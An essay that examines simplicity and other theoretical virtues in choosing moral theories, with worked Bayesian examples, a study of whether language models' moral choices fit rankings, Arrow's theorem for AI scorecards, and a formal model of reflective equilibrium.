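A moral theory can be simple because it has few principles, uses few basic concepts, can be stated briefly, or is easy to use. "An act is wrong if it is cruel, unfair, disloyal or dishonest" is a single principle that uses four moral concepts. "Don't cause suffering" and "relieve suffering when you can do so with little sacrifice" are two principles, but suffering is the basic concept in both.

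The number of principles alone is a poor test of simplicity, because anyone can join ten rules with "and" and call the result one principle. Zhao's definition avoids this problem by also counting basic concepts, since the combined principle still uses every concept in the original ten. A short principle is not necessarily simple either. "Obey the law" is only three words long, but its content fills thousands of pages of statutes.

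Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. It is simple in the first three senses but, like other forms of act-consequentialism, hard to apply case by case. Zhao notes that utilitarians since Mill have therefore offered secondary principles that are easier to apply and are meant to produce the most good on average.

People make everyday moral judgments easily but find it hard to state the principles behind them. Most people judge immediately that it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others, but philosophers still disagree about why. Zhao lists four explanations: that pushing the man uses him as a means, that it starts a new harm, that it is a physical assault, and that the harm comes about more directly than the good. A language model can also give a verdict in seconds, but that speed is not evidence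 that a short list of principles would reproduce its verdicts.

### Why fewer principles might be more likely to be true

Having few principles makes a theory easier to use, but it is less obvious why it should make the theory more likely to be true. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, asks what entitles philosophers to rely on simplicity at all. Zhao offers an answer for ethics, adapted from the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument about science. If two students hand in the same essay, it is much more likely that they worked together than that each happened to write the same words, because a single cause would explain the match without a coincidence.

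The moral version compares two hypotheses about a set of moral facts, such as that injuring people is wrong, that breaking promises is wrong and that failing to return a kindness is wrong.

1. On the pluralist hypothesis, these are separate duties with nothing deeper to connect them. Each of n kinds of act could be wrong or permissible regardless of the others, so there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible patterns of moral facts. Only one of them matches the actual facts.
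2. On the unified hypothesis, a single feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong. If there are m candidate features, there are only m possible patterns. Suppose that one of these matches the actual facts.
3. If each hypothesis treats all its patterns as equally likely, the probability of the actual facts is 1/2<sup>n</sup> on the pluralist hypothesis and 1/m on the unified one.
4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the odds that someone gave the two hypotheses beforehand by the ratio of these probabilities:

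$$\frac{P(\text{unified} \mid \text{facts})}{P(\text{pluralist} \mid \text{facts})} = \frac{P(\text{unified})}{P(\text{pluralist})} \times \frac{2^n}{m}$$

With ten kinds of act and 20 candidate features, the facts have a probability of 1/1024 under the pluralist hypothesis and 1/20 under the unified one. Someone who started out equally confident in both should now favour the unified hypothesis by about 51 to 1.

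The calculation takes the moral facts as given, whereas people have only fallible judgments about them. Suppose each of the ten judgments has a 10% chance of being mistaken. The pluralist hypothesis still gives every pattern of judgments a probability of 1/1024. If the best-fitting feature contradicts k of the judgments, and we count only that feature, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{1024}{20} \times 0.9^{\,10-k} \times 0.1^{\,k}$$

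The table shows the results, along with those for a 20% error rate.

| Judgments that the unified view contradicts | 10% error rate | 20% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leads by 18 to 1 | Leads by 5.5 to 1 |
| One | Leads by 2 to 1 | Leads by 1.4 to 1 |
| Two | Trails by 4.5 to 1 | Trails by 2.9 to 1 |
| Three | Trails by 41 to 1 | Trails by 12 to 1 |

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how many candidate features there are or how often moral judgments are mistaken. But they show how a simple theory can remain plausible after conflicting with one judgment and become doubtful after conflicting with two. The judgments would also have some probability under the other 19 features, which would help the unified view a little.

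The result depends heavily on the number of candidate features. With 1,000 instead of 20, the original lead of 51 to 1 disappears. There is also no obvious way to count features, since "causes suffering" and "causes suffering to someone who will remember it" could be two features or two versions of one.

Equal starting odds are also open to dispute. Zhao observes that moral naturalists, who think ethics describes part of the natural world, tend to expect simple theories because nature often has simple explanations. Non-naturalists think morality is separate from nature and have less reason to expect this. Someone who began by favouring pluralism 51 to 1 would end up undecided even if the unified view fitted perfectly. (The argument also treats moral theories as true or false, which moral anti-realists deny.)

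I think the weakest assumption is that pluralists should regard each duty as an independent coin toss. No pluralist thinks injuring people was as likely to be permissible as wrong. Suppose a pluralist had given each of the ten kinds of act a 90% probability of being wrong. The probability that all ten are wrong is then 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, and the pluralist hypothesis leads by 7 to 1. The two hypotheses tie if the probability for each kind of act is about 74%.

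A defender of the unified view could reply that the pluralist got the 90% by looking at the judgments that are supposed to be the evidence. Even if that is true, the unified theorist probably drew up the list of 20 features with the same judgments in mind.

The comparison also leaves out theories with two or three principles. There are 190 ways to choose two features from 20, and a theory on which either feature makes an act wrong could fit all ten judgments even if a single-feature theory contradicts two of them. At a 10% error rate, the two-feature theory would lead the original pluralist hypothesis by about 1.9 to 1, while the single-feature theory would trail it by 4.5 to 1. The argument therefore favours having few principles, but not always just one.

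### Fitting the judgments too closely

W. D. Ross, the best-known pluralist, warned in 1930 against "a hastily reached simplicity". He held that there are several basic duties, such as keeping promises and returning kindnesses, and that a weightier duty can override any of them in a particular case. Zhao explains that Ross thought these duties were self-evident, like mathematical axioms, to a mature person who considers them carefully. On that view, a theory that denies one of these duties is far more likely to be mistaken than the judgment that the duty exists. If the error rate in the illustration is only 1%, a unified view that contradicts even one judgment trails by about 2 to 1.

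Ross warned against haste, and he could have accepted a simpler theory that fitted everything he was sure of. The philosopher Douglas Portmore denies that simplicity is a virtue at all. In *Moral Theory* (2023), a draft book chapter, he argues that there are only four explanatory virtues: modesty, coherence, unifying power and predictive power. He also says a moral theory should neither overfit nor underfit its data, which for him are intuitions, or how things seem to us on reflection.

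Overfitting and underfitting are terms from statistics. Suppose a scientist plots 20 measurements that lie roughly along a straight line, with some scatter from measurement error. A curve that wiggles through every point overfits the data. It matches these measurements perfectly but will probably predict the next one badly, because it fits the errors as well as the pattern. If the points instead followed a bend, a straight line would underfit them because it would miss part of the pattern.

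This may explain much of simplicity's appeal without making it a virtue in itself. A theory with fewer adjustable parts is less able to fit errors in the data, so it will often predict better, and it may also unify more. But when the true relationship is curved, a straight line is simpler and predicts less well. Zhao penalises the pluralist hypothesis for a similar reason, since a theory that could have fitted any of 1,024 patterns gains little support from fitting the actual one.

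Powers gives an example based on Kant in *Moral Overfitting*. Kant held that we must treat humanity in every person as an end and never merely as a means, a principle that does not distinguish between men and women. Yet he also defended the husband's superiority over his wife, which most people around him thought unremarkable. A theorist could fit that opinion by adding to the principle a clause that gives husbands authority. Powers describes the result as an overfitted theory but does not claim that Kant reasoned this way.

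The only support for the extra clause is the opinion it was added to accommodate. The clause also makes the theory worse at new cases, because a theory that accepts inequality in marriage will probably accept it in pay and public life too. Finally, it hides a mistake in the data. If Kant had kept the original principle, its conflict with common opinion could have led him to question that opinion.

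Powers suspects that moral philosophers still overfit. They usually revise a principle when it gives the wrong result in an imagined case, and the cases have become very elaborate. In one by Frances Kamm, a trolley and a runaway tractor are heading for the same five people, and turning the trolley would kill one person whose body would stop the tractor. A principle that gives the right result here may need a clause that makes no difference in any other case.

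The practice is risky because a single wrong verdict can lead a theorist to abandon or complicate a good principle. Philosophers call a method with this weakness error-fragile. Williamson (2023) opens his discussion of the problem in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* by pointing out that few philosophers of science now accept that one observed counterexample is enough to refute a scientific theory, as a crude reading of Karl Popper has it.

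Powers would use simplicity only to break ties between theories that are equal in all other relevant respects. On this account, a better safeguard is for theorists to focus mainly on cases that a simple recipe can generate, such as "you can harm one person to save many", and to be slower to revise a principle because of a case that needs a special clause about a tractor.

Setting strange cases aside seems sensible for someone who wants a usable guide to ordinary decisions, though anyone looking for an exceptionless moral law would have to get the tractor case right too. The danger is that when two theories differ only on strange cases, a theorist who likes one of them could dismiss those cases as unfit for use. Powers admits that some odd cases may matter a great deal and offers no general rule for recognizing them.

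### Distrusting intuitions

Whether a theorist has overfitted depends on which judgments are mistaken, and philosophers disagree about how many are. Portmore thinks we are justified in believing that things are as they seem until we find grounds for doubt. Michael Huemer thinks we already have plenty of grounds for doubt. As Zhao reports, Huemer suspects that many moral intuitions come from parochial bias, framing effects and other unreliable processes, so he is willing to accept theories that overturn many of them.

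In *Why Health is not Special*, Hanson compares choosing moral principles to fitting a curve to data. If large regions of the data are suspect, the best curve will tend to run smoothly across them. Similarly, people who expect more error in their moral intuitions should prefer simpler moral principles. He says this might lead to a principle as simple as utilitarianism, but doesn't have to.

The worked example supports only part of this. When the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, a unified view loses less support from judgments that contradict it, but it also gains less from judgments that agree with it. If moral judgments were no more accurate than coin tosses, they would support neither hypothesis, and the choice between them would depend entirely on how likely each seemed beforehand. Distrusting moral judgments can keep a simple theory from being decisively rejected, but it won't make the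 theory clearly more likely than the alternative unless there was already some reason to expect simplicity.

Huemer's position is stronger if the errors have a common source. Suppose three of the ten judgments favour people like us, and there is a 10% chance that a single bias has corrupted all three. The odds are then about 2.4 to 1 in favour of a unified view that contradicts only those three, whereas they would be 41 to 1 against it if the errors were independent. Parochial bias could well be such a common source. But anyone who makes this argument has to explain why the intuition behind the simple principle, for example that only suffering matters, deserves more trust than the intuitions it replaces.

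### Whether models' choices fit a ranking

A related question is whether a short description can capture a language model's moral choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for one such description, a ranking of seven moral principles. The principles were authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. They come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into basic kinds.

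A ranking must be transitive, so a model that judges A at least as wrong as B, and B at least as wrong as C, must also judge A at least as wrong as C. Seven items form 21 pairs, so there are 2,097,152 ways to pick the worse item in every pair, and only 5,040 of them (0.24%) fit a ranking. A ranking is therefore a much simpler hypothesis than 21 unconnected choices, in the same sense that a unified moral theory is simpler than ten unconnected duties.

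The test used one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, one for each principle, in six blocks of decreasing severity. In the most severe block, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care), a woman sprays graffiti on the courthouse steps (authority), and an American ambassador in Britain jokes about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty). The model was given two situations, numbered 1 and 2, and had to answer with the number of the worse one. Each pair appeared in both orders, which made 12 vignette sets for each of five models, or 60 in all.

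Wasson and colleagues read off the probability that the model's first token would be "1" or "2" instead of counting answers over repeated runs. The same prompt gives the same probabilities, so randomness between runs shouldn't affect the results.

They compared these probabilities with three ranking models, which are mathematical descriptions of how someone with a ranking might choose:

- The weak utility model requires a single ranking. In every pair, the language model must give at least a 50% probability to the situation that ranks as worse.
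- The high certainty model is the same, except that the probability must be at least 90%.
- The general random utility model allows a mixture of rankings. The probability of choosing A over B must equal the combined weight of the rankings that put A above B. This might suit a system that serves people with different moral outlooks.

The table shows how many of its 12 sets each language model passed.

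| Language model | One ranking, 50% | One ranking, 90% | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets (60%), far more than the 0.24% expected if the preferred item in each pair were random. So although Wasson and colleagues stress how often the models failed, the models' choices have a good deal of structure. That structure is often weak, as with DeepSeek, for which a single ranking fitted nine sets but never at the 90% level.

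The low score for mixtures is harder to interpret, because a model with a very clear ranking can fail that test. Suppose a model picks A over B 99% of the time and B over C 99% of the time. Any mixture of rankings that produces those figures must give at least 98% of its weight to rankings that put A above C. If the model picks A over C only 95% of the time, it therefore fails, even though a single ranking describes its choices almost perfectly. GPT-5.2 passed the 90% test and failed the mixture test on the same set in the fourth block.

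### Reversing the order

Swapping the order of situations 1 and 2 should make no difference, but it changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of language model and severity block. In eight of the 30, it changed whether any single ranking fitted. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders in three of its six blocks, DeepSeek in one, and the other models in none.

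These changes vary greatly in size. In the most severe block, GPT-5.2 only swapped authority and sanctity, which were adjacent in its ranking. In the fifth block, 20 of Gemini's 21 preferences reversed. The same happened to Llama 4 in that block and to Grok in the first.

In 20 of the 21 pairs, Gemini favoured the same number regardless of which situation had it. The obvious explanation is that Gemini tends to favour one position, but that is hard to reconcile with its ranking in the original order, which was identical to GPT-5.2's. A mistake in recording which situation was which would produce the same reversal. The raw probabilities are public, so other researchers can check.

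Changes from one block to another are less troubling. Ross would expect them, because he holds that a serious breach of loyalty can outweigh a trivial unfairness, and vice versa. Wasson and colleagues also say such changes may be reasonable.

Averaging can hide this variation. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 probabilities for each pair of principles, the averages for four of the five language models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four models put physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people do. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture even though none of its individual sets did.

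Part of the reason is that averaging moves the probabilities towards 50% when a model's preferences point in opposite directions in different sets. A mixture fits 21 fifty-fifty choices perfectly if it gives half the weight to any ranking and half to its reverse. Wasson and colleagues say that the averaged rankings matched none of the individual ones, but in their tables GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as its ranking in the fourth block, in both orders.

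The results apply to models answering immediately, because Wasson and colleagues had to switch reasoning off to read the probabilities. They left out Anthropic's Claude models because those models don't provide probabilities. Models that reason before answering might or might not produce steadier rankings.

### A short description is not a reason

Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show that a model weighs moral values. Wasson and colleagues call transitivity necessary but not sufficient for that kind of competence. A program that stored seven numbers and always picked the situation with the higher one would pass every single-ranking test, even if the numbers were random. A few principles can also describe a model's choices compactly without the model using them, just as Kepler's laws describe the motion of the planets although the planets don't calculate their orbits.

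The data from this test also fit more than one short description. GPT-5.2's ranking of the seven principles in the first block correctly predicts 17 of its 21 preferences in the fourth, with the situations in their original order. This could reflect a fairly stable ranking of values, but it could also reflect the severity of the situations. People had rated how wrong each situation was, and the rule "pick the one that people rate as worse" does about as well as the ranking, correctly predicting 17 of the 20 preferences in the fourth block where the ratings differ.

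New cases could help show whether a ranking of values or severity better explains GPT-5.2's choices. A tester could pair a light pinch with a serious betrayal of a friend. If GPT-5.2 chose the pinch as worse, that would support the ranking of values. If it chose the betrayal, severity would look like the better explanation. Powers doubts that moral philosophers can test their theories on held-back judgments in this way, because they have too few good judgments and can't easily tell when a prediction is wrong. Testers who only want to describe a model's choices have neither problem. They can generate as many new choices as they like, and a prediction is correct if the model makes the predicted choice, whether or not that choice is morally right.

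## Trading one virtue against another

Suppose an evaluator has tested three AI systems and ranked them on three theoretical virtues.

| Virtue | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A | B | C |
| Scope | B | C | A |
| Simplicity | C | A | B |

To get an overall ranking, the evaluator compares the systems in pairs and prefers the one that does better on at least two of the three virtues. A beats B on consistency and simplicity, B beats C on consistency and scope, and C beats A on scope and simplicity. Each system loses to one of the others, so there is no overall winner.

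A knockout contest would produce a winner but hide the problem, because the evaluator could get any result by choosing the order of the matches. If A meets B first and the winner meets C, C wins. If B meets C first, A wins, and if A meets C first, B wins.

### Arrow's theorem

The same circle can arise when three voters rank three candidates. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that choosing a theory by Kuhn's criteria has the same formal structure as an election. Each criterion acts as a voter, and its ballot ranks the rival theories from best to worst. That makes it possible to apply a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow proposed four conditions for a reasonable rule, which for AI systems would be:

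- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces an overall ranking however the virtues rank the systems.
- Weak Pareto: if one system beats another on every virtue, it ranks higher overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two systems depends only on how the virtues rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no virtue is so powerful that the system it favours always ranks higher overall.

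Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all four conditions when there are three or more options. Majority comparison fails because it doesn't always produce a ranking. A points system always produces one, but it violates independence. Suppose a system gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, so A, B and C have three points each. If C then gets worse and falls behind A on scope, and nothing else changes, A has four points and B has three. A is now ahead of B even though neither has changed.

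Okasha points out that this problem is different from Kuhn's. Kuhn thought there were many acceptable ways to combine the criteria and no neutral way to choose among them, but if Arrow's conditions are reasonable, there is no acceptable way to combine them.

The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, and most of Kuhn's own examples, such as Ptolemy against Copernicus, are of that kind. But climate scientists compare many climate models, and anyone choosing a chatbot also has more than two options.

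Another option is to let one virtue be a dictator. A strict empiricist might let fit with the data decide and use the other virtues only to break ties. Okasha objects that someone still has to rank the tie-breakers, and that data contain errors, so the theory that fits best may be overfitted. On a scorecard for AI systems, ties would be rare, so the tie-breakers would hardly ever matter. If consistency came first, a system with a flip rate of 7.1% would rank above one with a rate of 7.3%, however much better the second did on scope.

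Michael Morreau has challenged the condition of unrestricted domain. He argues that if one theory is simpler than another, that could not have been otherwise, so a rule doesn't need to handle the reverse ranking. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, largely accepts this about simplicity, but replies that versions of Arrow's theorem hold even when many rankings are impossible. It was still partly open whether one holds when simplicity is fixed and accuracy can vary. John Weymark had found a rule that meets the other three conditions if neither virtue allows ties. But in that case, among any three theories, one virtue alone decides at least one pair.

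Morreau's point may apply even better to moral theories than to scientific ones, since a moral theory's internal consistency and scope also seem to be fixed. It is less helpful for AI systems, because system A might have been less consistent than system B with slightly different training, and an evaluator should choose a rule before seeing the results.

### Scores instead of rankings

According to Okasha, the most promising way around Arrow's theorem comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who noticed how little information Arrow's rules use. A ranking shows that A is more consistent than B, but not by how much. To escape the theorem, the evaluator needs both to measure these gaps and to compare a gain on one virtue with a loss on another. Bayesian reasoning, for example, avoids Arrow's result because it combines probabilities instead of rankings.

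Many measures of moral reasoning are numerical. Suppose AI system A gives matching verdicts on 90% of reworded cases and its principles settle 40% of new cases, while system B's figures are 80% and 60%. B is 11% less consistent than A but has 50% more scope. An evaluator could multiply each system's two figures, which gives 0.36 for A and 0.48 for B and so ranks B higher. This rule satisfies Arrow's conditions once they are restated for scores.

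But other rules satisfy them too. The evaluator could record flips instead of matches, which gives 10% for A and 20% for B. Dividing scope by the flip rate then gives 4 for A and 3 for B, so A now ranks higher on the same measurements. Raising the share of matches to the fourth power before multiplying also puts A ahead. Okasha concludes that escaping Arrow's problem this way seems to bring back Kuhn's problem, in which many rules are acceptable and there is no way to choose among them.

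Some philosophers have proposed using grades instead of numbers. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* uses grades to get around Okasha's result, and Boyer Kassem (2026) returns to the idea in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*. An evaluator might grade a system's consistency "good" if its flip rate is below 5%, and its scope "good" if its principles settle at least half of new cases. The grades can be compared across virtues, but whoever sets the thresholds decides how much consistency is worth how much scope.

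### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting judgments and principles until they fit together, also requires trade-offs, though writers who describe it rarely say how to make them. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the method into rules that a computer can follow, which required them to choose weights.

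The formal model starts with a pool of sentences about a topic and a list of which sentences follow from which. A person's commitments are the sentences the person accepts. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the pool, which serve as its principles, and its content is everything that follows from them, including the principles themselves. Three measures score each combination of commitments and theory, and all three use the function

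$$G(x) = 1 - x^2$$

If N is the number of sentences in the pool, counting a sentence and its negation as one, the measures are:

- Account, or how well the theory matches the commitments: $A = G\left(\frac{u + 0.3v}{N}\right)$. Here u is the number of commitments that don't follow from the theory, and v is the number of sentences that follow from the theory but on which the person has no view.
- Systematicity, the formal model's version of simplicity: $S = G\left(\frac{p - 1}{q}\right)$. Here p is the number of principles and q the number of sentences in the theory's content. A theory with no principles scores 0.
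- Faithfulness to the starting point: $F = G\left(\frac{m}{N}\right)$. Here m is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

$$Z = \alpha_A A + \alpha_S S + \alpha_F F$$

G squares the shortfall, so small failures lower the score only slightly and larger ones lower it disproportionately more. In a pool of seven sentences, dropping one initial commitment lowers faithfulness by 1/49, and dropping two lowers it by 4/49.

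The computer begins with the initial commitments and finds the theory that gives the highest Z. Then it holds the theory fixed and finds the best commitments, and it repeats the two steps until nothing changes. This doesn't always find the best combination overall, because each step changes only one side. Beisbart and colleagues found that it reached the best combination in 95% of 500 runs from random starting points, and in 88% of another 500 runs with random weights.

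### One stray judgment

Beisbart and colleagues' main examples use seven sentences without content, labelled s1 to s7. The table replaces these with moral sentences that follow from each other in the same pattern. The last column shows what the person accepts at the start of the example called case D.

| Label | Sentence | Given s1 | Given s2 | At the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Breaking a promise is always wrong | True | False | No view |
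| s2 | An act is wrong if, and only if, it harms someone | False | True | No view |
| s3 | It is wrong to break a promise to a bank | True | Open | Accepted |
| s4 | It is wrong to break a promise to a dying man, even if this harms nobody | True | False | Accepted |
| s5 | It is wrong to break a promise to fetch a neighbour's medicine, so that she falls ill | True | True | Accepted |
| s6 | It is permissible to break a promise of secrecy if this harms nobody | False | True | Rejected |
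| s7 | It is wrong to injure a stranger by pushing him down the stairs | Open | True | Accepted |

The promise principle, s1, fits everything the person believes about promises but doesn't cover the stranger on the stairs. The harm principle, s2, covers the stranger but conflicts with two of the judgments about promises. The obvious choice is to adopt the promise principle and then decide what to do about the stranger. There are three main options, and each lowers just one of the measures by 1/49. Beisbart and colleagues give account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10, which leads to these scores:

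| What happens to the judgment about the stranger | Loss | Z |
|---|---|---|
| The person drops it | Faithfulness weight ÷ 49 | 0.998 |
| The person keeps it, though it follows from no principle | Account weight ÷ 49 | 0.993 |
| The person makes it a second principle | Systematicity weight ÷ 49 | 0.989 |

No other combination does better than the best of these, so the result depends only on which weight is lowest. Here faithfulness has the lowest weight, so the person ends up with one principle about promises and no view on whether it is wrong to push a stranger down the stairs. If faithfulness outweighed systematicity, the person would keep that judgment. With equal weights, all three options tie, so an evaluator who chose equal weights to avoid taking sides would not find a single best option.

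Beisbart and colleagues call the result for case D plausible, and it does look plausible when s7 is only a label. But no sensible person would give up the judgment about the stranger for such a small gain in simplicity. Part of the problem is that the formal model treats every commitment as equally firm. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this and say one could easily add weights for individual commitments, though that would mean more weights to choose.

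The size of the pool matters as well. Suppose it grew to ten sentences by adding two more judgments about injuries, both accepted at the start, and the principle that injuring people is wrong, from which all three injury judgments follow. Adopting this principle alongside the promise principle would lower systematicity by 0.0055 and preserve every initial commitment. The best alternative would lose 0.0075. So under the same weights, an injury judgment that would be dropped on its own is kept when it shares a principle with two others.

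Even with the weights fixed, the process can lead to more than one theory. In case C, the person starts with the same commitments, except that they now accept s6, the judgment that breaking a promise of secrecy is permissible if it harms nobody. The promise principle and the harm principle then lead to equally good results, and the computer reaches one or the other by chance. Two people could therefore start with the same judgments, use the same weights and end up with opposed moral theories.

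### Theories that imply almost nothing

The measure of systematicity gives any theory with only one principle a perfect score of 1, however little follows from it, because p − 1 is then zero. "It is wrong to break a promise to a bank" scores as well as "breaking a promise is always wrong", although nothing else in the pool follows from the sentence about banks. Beisbart and colleagues say that a theory's systematicity should increase with its content, but under their formula it does so only for theories with at least two principles.

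When faithfulness has a low weight, giving up nearly all the initial commitments lowers the score only slightly. Suppose the person in case D keeps only the judgment about banks and makes it the whole theory. Account and systematicity are then perfect. Four of the five initial commitments are gone, but with a weight of 0.10 on faithfulness, Z falls only to 0.967. A better score is still available, but a lower weight on faithfulness would bring this one closer to 1.

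Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, call such outcomes, with a single commitment and a single principle, trivial. They simulated the original formal model and three variants over a wide range of weights and starting points, and checked how often trivial outcomes occurred. They also assessed other measures of systematicity because the original measure had shortcomings. The behaviour of all four versions depended crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences in the pool. They therefore draw no general conclusion about which version performs best, and say that the choice should depend on the context.

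Changing a measure can also change what the weights mean. If p/q replaced (p − 1)/q, a single principle from which nothing else follows would score 0. The promise principle would score about 0.97 alone and about 0.92 with the judgment about the stranger added as a second principle. Faithfulness would then need more than 2.6 times the weight of systematicity for adopting the second principle to beat dropping the judgment, whereas under the original formula it only needed more weight than systematicity. Saying that simplicity counts for 55% of a score therefore means little without the formula for simplicity.

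### Weights on a scorecard

The same applies to a scorecard for AI systems. Suppose the three systems from the start of this section are scored out of 100 on each virtue, and an evaluator takes a weighted average of their scores. The last four columns show the averages with equal weights, and with half the weight on one virtue and a quarter on each of the other two.

| System | Consistency | Scope | Simplicity | Equal weights | Half on consistency | Half on scope | Half on simplicity |
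|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 90 | 40 | 70 | 72.5 | 75 | 62.5 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 67.5 | 70 | 72.5 |

A different system wins depending on which virtue gets half the weight. The evaluator can't choose the weighting from the scores alone, because the choice depends on a partly moral judgment about what matters. An inconsistent chatbot may give opposite advice to two people with the same problem, while one whose principles have little scope may give no useful advice to people with unusual problems. To weight consistency against scope, an evaluator has to decide which of these is worse, and by how much.

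The evaluator also influences the result by deciding what counts as a separate virtue. Suppose an evaluator split simplicity into few principles, few basic concepts and brevity, and C did best on all three, followed by A and then B. With one vote for each virtue, simplicity would have three of the five votes, and C would beat both rivals. The circle would disappear even though no one had argued that simplicity matters more than consistency.

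In *Virtuously Circular*, Freivogel (2023) proposes that people who use theoretical virtues in reflective equilibrium should select, specify, weight and combine them according to their aims. This seems right for scorecards too. Someone choosing a chatbot to answer routine questions about a hospital's consent rules has good reason to put consistency first. Someone choosing a research assistant to explore new moral problems might care more about scope. But a scorecard meant for everyone has no single purpose that could settle the weights.

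Beisbart and colleagues describe three positions on how the weights should be set. Particular weights, or a narrow range of them, could be part of reflective equilibrium itself; the weights could depend on the topic and context; or the person using the method could choose them. Beisbart and colleagues don't pick one of these positions, but they point out that some familiar disputes depend on the answer. For example, critics say reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and whether it is depends largely on how much weight faithfulness gets.

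Evaluators don't always need exact weights. If one system is better than another on every virtue, it ranks higher whatever the weights are. Beisbart and colleagues prove that, in the formal model, if several sets of weights lead to the same best outcome, so does any set between them. This result carries over to weighted averages.

An evaluator could therefore ask critics for the most extreme weights they would defend, and test only those. Suppose the critics agree that consistency should get between 40% and 60% of the weight, with the rest split equally between scope and simplicity. If A leads B by 72 to 71 at one end of that range and by 78 to 74 at the other, with C third both times, then A wins everywhere in between. If the winner changes within the range, publishing the separate scores and showing where the change happens would be more honest than announcing a single winner.

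### Why disagreement about weights can help

Kuhn didn't think scientists needed to agree on weights. He wrote in his 1962 book, and repeated in his later lecture, that lifelong resistance to a new theory doesn't violate scientific standards. He also thought disagreement could be useful to science. If every astronomer had applied the same weights before Kepler's revision, they might all have rejected the Copernican system, and nobody would have improved it. Shared weights that favoured novelty might have led them to abandon established theories too early. When scientists weigh the criteria differently, some develop the new theory while others defend the old one, and the community learns more about both before it has to choose.

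Evaluators of AI systems could also benefit from weighting these virtues differently. One who cares most about consistency may discover that a chatbot gives opposite advice to two people in the same position, while one who cares about scope may find kinds of questions that its principles don't cover. If there were a single official scorecard, developers could raise their scores by neglecting whatever it left out. That would be harder with several scorecards that used different weights.

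The comparison with science has limits. Astronomers who disagreed about Copernicus could later compare Kepler's predictions with the positions of the planets, but it is much less clear what could settle a disagreement about moral reasoning. A community of researchers can also spread its risks by following several approaches at once. A person who asks one chatbot for advice gets an answer based on one set of priorities, usually without knowing what they are.

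Disagreement about weights can be useful without all weights being equally good. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to calling the criteria "values" or "virtues" because those words suggest that people choose them freely and that nobody has to be wrong when values conflict. Some weights are clearly bad for a given purpose. An evaluator who counted only consistency would give top marks to a chatbot that called everything permissible, and anyone looking for moral advice could fairly call that a mistake.

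## Whether the virtues are neutral between moral theories

Suppose a utilitarian and a follower of W. D. Ross, who believes in several separate duties, have to grade the same chatbot. They will disagree about many of its verdicts. But perhaps they could both grade it on consistency, scope and simplicity without giving up anything they believe about morality. The argument goes like this:

1. Evaluators can define the virtues without using moral terms.
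2. Supporters of rival moral theories accept the virtues.
3. Applying the virtues doesn't favour one moral theory in advance.
4. So evaluators can use the virtues to assess AI moral reasoning without taking sides.

Some researchers already rely on a modest version of this neutrality. Snoswell and colleagues want evaluators to assess reasonableness and consistency because reasonable people disagree about verdicts. MINT Research Lab, now at Johns Hopkins University, tests properties of good reasoning that it calls "still disputed, but plausibly less so". One is whether a model notices what matters, but a utilitarian and a follower of Ross would disagree about what matters. Another is whether a model's judgments fit together, which seems closer to common ground.

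### Defining the virtues without moral terms

The first premise works best for internal consistency. Anyone who understands the word "not" can see that "the lie is wrong" and "the lie is not wrong" contradict each other, whatever they think about lying.

Scope is harder to measure neutrally, because an evaluator who counts how many new moral questions a principle settles has to know which questions are moral. Kant thought that people have a duty to develop their talents. Scanlon's contractualism covers only what people owe to each other, so it doesn't address a gifted pianist who stops practising and lets nobody down. If the test includes her case, contractualism scores lower. Whether the test should include it depends on whether people have duties to themselves, which is itself an ethical question.

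Simplicity has a similar problem. The philosopher of science John Norton points out in *Simplicity as a Surrogate* that how simple a description is depends on the language used to give it. It isn't obvious, for example, how many basic concepts utilitarianism needs. It seems to need only one, well-being, but some philosophers think well-being consists of several goods, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship, which might each count as a separate concept. And a follower of Ross could coin the word "dutiful" for acts that keep promises, repay kindnesses and so on, then state the whole theory in a few words. Most people would call that cheating, but they need a view about which moral concepts are basic to say why.

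### Which theories benefit

The third premise is harder to defend. In what Zhao calls "radical moral theorizing", consistency, simplicity and explanatory depth often outweigh agreement with existing moral judgments. (A theory has depth if its basic principles are far enough from particular cases to explain them.) This approach favours utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, which each have a single basic principle. People who give existing judgments more weight are more likely to accept something like Ross's list of duties, or particularism.

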